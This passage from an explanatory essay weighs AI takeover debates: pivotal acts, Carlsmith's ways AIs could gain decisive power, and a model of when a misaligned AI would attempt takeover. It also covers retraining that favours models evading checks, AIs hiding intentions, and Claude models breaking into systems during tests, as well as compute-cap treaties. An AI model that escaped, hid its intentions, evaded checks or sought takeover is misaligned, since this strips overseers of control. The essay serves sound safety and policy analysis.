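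Critch thinks the plan would do harm long before anyone carried it out. Rivals who feared an attack on their property would race harder and take more risks. Other institutions would not want to cooperate with the developer, and its staff would start to distrust each other as the team grew. If the developer ever got the technology, it would feel pressure to use it before somebody stopped it. Critch thinks humanity should be able to shut down hardware in an emergency, for example if an AI had escaped onto the internet, but he thinks AI developers should not be the ones planning to build that capability.

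Christiano adds that a developer powerful enough to restrict the world's computers could also dictate everything else, and that existing states would correctly see it as a threat to their survival. He thinks a political agreement to restrict computers would be an unusual success by historical standards, but he gives it a much higher chance than Yudkowsky gives humanity of surviving.

The usual answer to Critch is that "humanity should do this" is not a plan if humanity won't listen. As one reader pointed out, people who favour unilateral acts are mostly pessimistic about persuading institutions such as the United Nations, and don't necessarily think force is good in itself.

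Critch's June 2022 follow-up, *Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes*, suggested reaching the same result through many acts by many institutions. One example was an "AI immune system", with a much more secure internet and a worldwide network of devices that could shut down equipment running rogue AI. Yudkowsky asked who would control the network, and what would happen to countries that refused to let anyone monitor their computers. He said he had chosen the phrase "burn all GPUs" to be frank about how scary such things are, whereas vague proposals sound gentler than they would be in practice. This criticism is fair, since the immune system might need as much force as a pivotal act. But institutions could at least try a monitoring scheme in one country and change it if it went wrong.

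Another commenter on Critch's follow-up worried that disapproval would stop people from discussing pivotal acts at all, so that if one became necessary, an unprepared developer might rush into it. The commenter also pointed out that causing less harm yourself doesn't always mean that less harm happens. American restrictions on COVID-19 tests early in the pandemic reduced the harm from bad tests, but the shortage of tests did much more harm. Similarly, rules that slow down only the most careful AI developer might leave the outcome to a careless one. These concerns are a good reason to study pivotal acts openly, but they don't answer Critch's objection to developers preparing to carry them out.

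### Does a first critical try have to come?

Abandoning pivotal acts would not necessarily avoid a first critical try. In Yudkowsky's account, that try comes when an AI first becomes intelligent enough that it would kill everyone if it were misaligned, whether or not anyone has given it a dangerous job. For example, it might get onto the internet without permission and build something smarter than itself on hacked computers. He accepts that people can learn from weaker AIs beforehand.

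Christiano agrees that alignment has to work the first time in that situation, but he objects that Yudkowsky often treats this as meaning people could learn nothing about alignment from earlier experiments and failures. Another critic suggested that "last try" would be a better name, because developers will have aligned many weaker general-purpose AIs by then.

Carlsmith pointed out in 2024 that how worrying it is to need to be right the first time depends on how likely failure is and how much people can learn about it in safer conditions. Someone who drinks from a new bottle of water cannot learn from the mistake if it contains a deadly poison, but this is so unlikely that nobody worries. Carlsmith then asked whether AIs must ever gain a *decisive strategic advantage*, roughly the ability to kill or disempower all humans if they try, and distinguished four ways they could gain one.

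| Which AIs could disempower humanity | What would have to go wrong | Could people avoid giving AIs this power? |
|---|---|---|
| One AI alone | That AI tries | Plausibly, and they should work towards it |
| Several AIs working together | They all try, and they coordinate | Harder, because people may need some AIs to guard against others |
| Several AIs acting separately over a short time | They all seek power at around the same time | Harder still, because preventing coordination isn't enough |
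| Several AIs acting separately over a long time | They all seek power, and people fail to correct them in time | Easier than over a short time, because people have longer to respond |

Carlsmith wants to ensure that no single AI can ever take over the world. The GPU task would require an AI that could disable every GPU against everyone's resistance, and such an AI could take over the world, or nearly could. Giving up on such acts would therefore remove one reason to create the most dangerous situation in the table. People would also have to keep their own defences, including other AIs, strong enough to resist any one system.

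However, if AIs are guarding people against other AIs, safety depends on the guards not rebelling too. Carlsmith suggests they could do so without planning it together, since a war or natural disaster could give many AIs an opportunity at once, or some might join a takeover that another had started. He thinks people will find it difficult to avoid giving AIs this kind of collective power if development continues unabated.

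### Small steps across a line

The 2026 reviewer's main answer to Yudkowsky is that developers only need methods that carry over from one model to the next, such as from GPT-5.2 to GPT-5.4, so the distribution shift is small each time. A method that controlled GPT-3's behavior doesn't have to work on GPT-5.4. Christiano had similarly argued that developers can keep training an AI as its intelligence grows.

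Defenders of Yudkowsky's view reply that a series of small steps can still lead from mistakes people can learn from to mistakes that kill them. One commenter on the 2026 review compared the danger to a graph that stays flat for a long time and then turns upwards. Developers advancing at a steady pace would see little change before the upturn and might conclude that their methods were working.

A researcher at OpenAI made the opposite case in a review of Yudkowsky and Soares's *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). If AIs are becoming more inclined to pursue goals of their own, the researcher expects them to cause a series of increasingly large accidents long before they could kill everyone. Current AIs aren't perfect at anything, so they are unlikely to be perfect at hiding their intentions, and with many copies of models from several companies in use, some would probably reveal them.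 The researcher still thinks humanity could waste all these chances to correct the problem.

A simple model shows when those warnings would come. Suppose a misaligned AI values a successful takeover at 1, a failed attempt at 0 and continuing to obey at $v$, somewhere in between. If its chance of success is $p$, it should try only when

$$p>v$$

As AIs become more capable, $p$ may rise smoothly, but the AI's behaviour changes suddenly when $p$ passes $v$. If $v$ is 0.95, because the AI expects better opportunities later, its first attempt will almost certainly succeed, and people will have had no warning. If $v$ is 0.1, perhaps because its developer is about to replace it, an attempt made as soon as $p$ passes 0.1 will fail about nine times in ten.

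Early warnings therefore depend on some AIs being impatient or careless. The Claude models that broke into real systems during cybersecurity tests were careless. Such failures give developers evidence about recklessness, but less about how a patient AI would behave.

Developers might also misread the evidence. If they train each model until it stops misbehaving in tests, the rate of visible misbehaviour will fall whether the models have become safer or only better at hiding it. Anthropic's *Putting up Bumpers* (2025) acknowledges this problem in its plan for learning by trial and error. Under this plan, the developer would examine a model with several largely independent methods, such as reading its internal activity and testing it with difficult situations. If any method found signs of misalignment, the developer would look for the cause, undo part of the training and try again.

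Every retry favours models that can pass the checks, including any that pass by evading them. Anthropic's essay suggests that a good and varied set of checks might still work after thousands of retries, but that with only two or three checks, a dangerous model could get through after a handful. The plan is for AIs of about human-expert ability, and its main assumptions would probably start to fail for AIs that reason much better than people. By then, Anthropic hopes to have reliable AIs that can do research and help find better methods.

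That hope depends on having time to use them. A comment on *Critical review of Christiano's disagreements with Yudkowsky* warns that gradual progress could still end in a jump to superintelligence. It would be hard to stop at an AI that can do research by itself but is not yet much more capable than people.

Even if there is no such jump, developers would have to succeed repeatedly, as one commenter on the OpenAI researcher's review pointed out. If each new generation of AI has a 1 per cent chance of causing an irreversible catastrophe, the chance of getting through 50 generations is $0.99^{50}$, or about 61 per cent. But if the risk starts at 5 per cent and halves with each generation, because earlier AIs help to make later ones safer, the chance of survival stays at about 90 per cent however many generations follow. Taking small steps is therefore much safer if safety research keeps ahead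 of the growing danger, but small steps do not guarantee that it will.

Lawfare's review of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* calls the book's central thesis unproven, partly because nobody knows what will happen before the first superhuman AI is built. The evidence so far favours Christiano on how AI would develop and how useful it would be along the way, but it can't yet show whether lessons from weaker AIs will apply to one that could take over.

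### Limits set by governments

Governments could stop dangerous projects without training an AI to do it. Yudkowsky and Soares now advocate an international ban on developing superintelligence, and their book's website includes one proposal for enforcing such a ban, MIRI's *A Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*. The 2026 reviewer saw this as evidence against the claim in *AGI Ruin* that people can't just decide not to build advanced AI. The two positions are compatible, because Yudkowsky had made an exception for a worldwide halt to progress in hardware and software. He had considered such a halt politically unachievable, but the largest projects are now easier to find because training the leading models takes far more computing power than it did in 2022.

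*An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023) proposed a worldwide moratorium on dangerous AI development, borrowing principles from the treaties on nuclear and chemical weapons. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues on MIRI's technical governance team drafted a more detailed agreement in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025). Their agreement would begin with the United States and China.

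Under the agreement described in MIRI's *Summary* (2026), inspectors would monitor any training that used more than 10<sup>22</sup> arithmetic operations, and training above 10<sup>24</sup> would be prohibited. By 2025, developers had trained about 30 models with more than ten times that limit. Countries would also have to move any group of chips with more computing power than 16 Nvidia H100s into monitored buildings. Sixteen H100s cost roughly $500,000 in total in 2025. Each can do about 10<sup>15</sup> operations a second in a number format commonly used for training, so 16 running at full speed would reach the monitoring threshold in about a week and the prohibited one in about two years.

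Such limits are practical because few companies can make the most advanced chips. Nvidia designs most AI chips, the Taiwanese company TSMC manufactures most of them, and TSMC depends on machines that only the Dutch company ASML makes. Better algorithms could still make a small number of chips dangerous, so the agreement would also restrict research into more efficient training. A technical body could lower the thresholds as methods improved, and its director could make emergency changes for up to 30 days without the member governments' approval.

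Governments could rehearse much of this before relying on it. MIRI suggests that the United States and China begin by tracking chips at home and sharing limited information, then test inspection methods together before agreeing to binding limits. If inspectors missed a hidden group of chips in a trial, governments could improve the inspections and try again. They could not try again if a secret project built a superintelligence, so inspectors would have to catch cheating early.

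The main obstacle is political. Axios reports that in September 2026 the US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, said "We can't pause", because China would not. MIRI answers that political will often seems absent until a crisis or near miss suddenly creates it. That has happened with other policies, but it may not happen here in time. Critch's advice to show outsiders convincing evidence could help, and so could AIs that make the risks easier to demonstrate.

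Governments might also restrain each other without a treaty. In 2025 Center for AI Safety director Dan Hendrycks, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt, and Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI, proposed a form of deterrence called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction. A country that saw a rival trying to gain overwhelming power through AI would threaten to sabotage the rival's project. If the threat were credible, neither country would gain much from racing ahead. Sabotage could range from covert interference to a military attack on a data centre.

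This would be a much smaller task than burning all GPUs, and people could direct it one project at a time. But nobody has tested whether such threats would prevent an AI race. A government might misjudge how close its rival was, or attack one site while the project continued at another. The rival might retaliate, and two nuclear powers could end up at war. Sabotage can also spread well beyond its target even after careful rehearsal, as Stuxnet did.

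MIRI's proposed agreement also allows targeted cyber or military action, but only in an emergency or after other methods have failed. Governments would have to explain publicly why they had acted, minimize harm to others and stop once the dangerous work ended. These requirements resemble those for the AI in the GPU task, but here a council of member governments would review each operation and could insist on changes before the next one.
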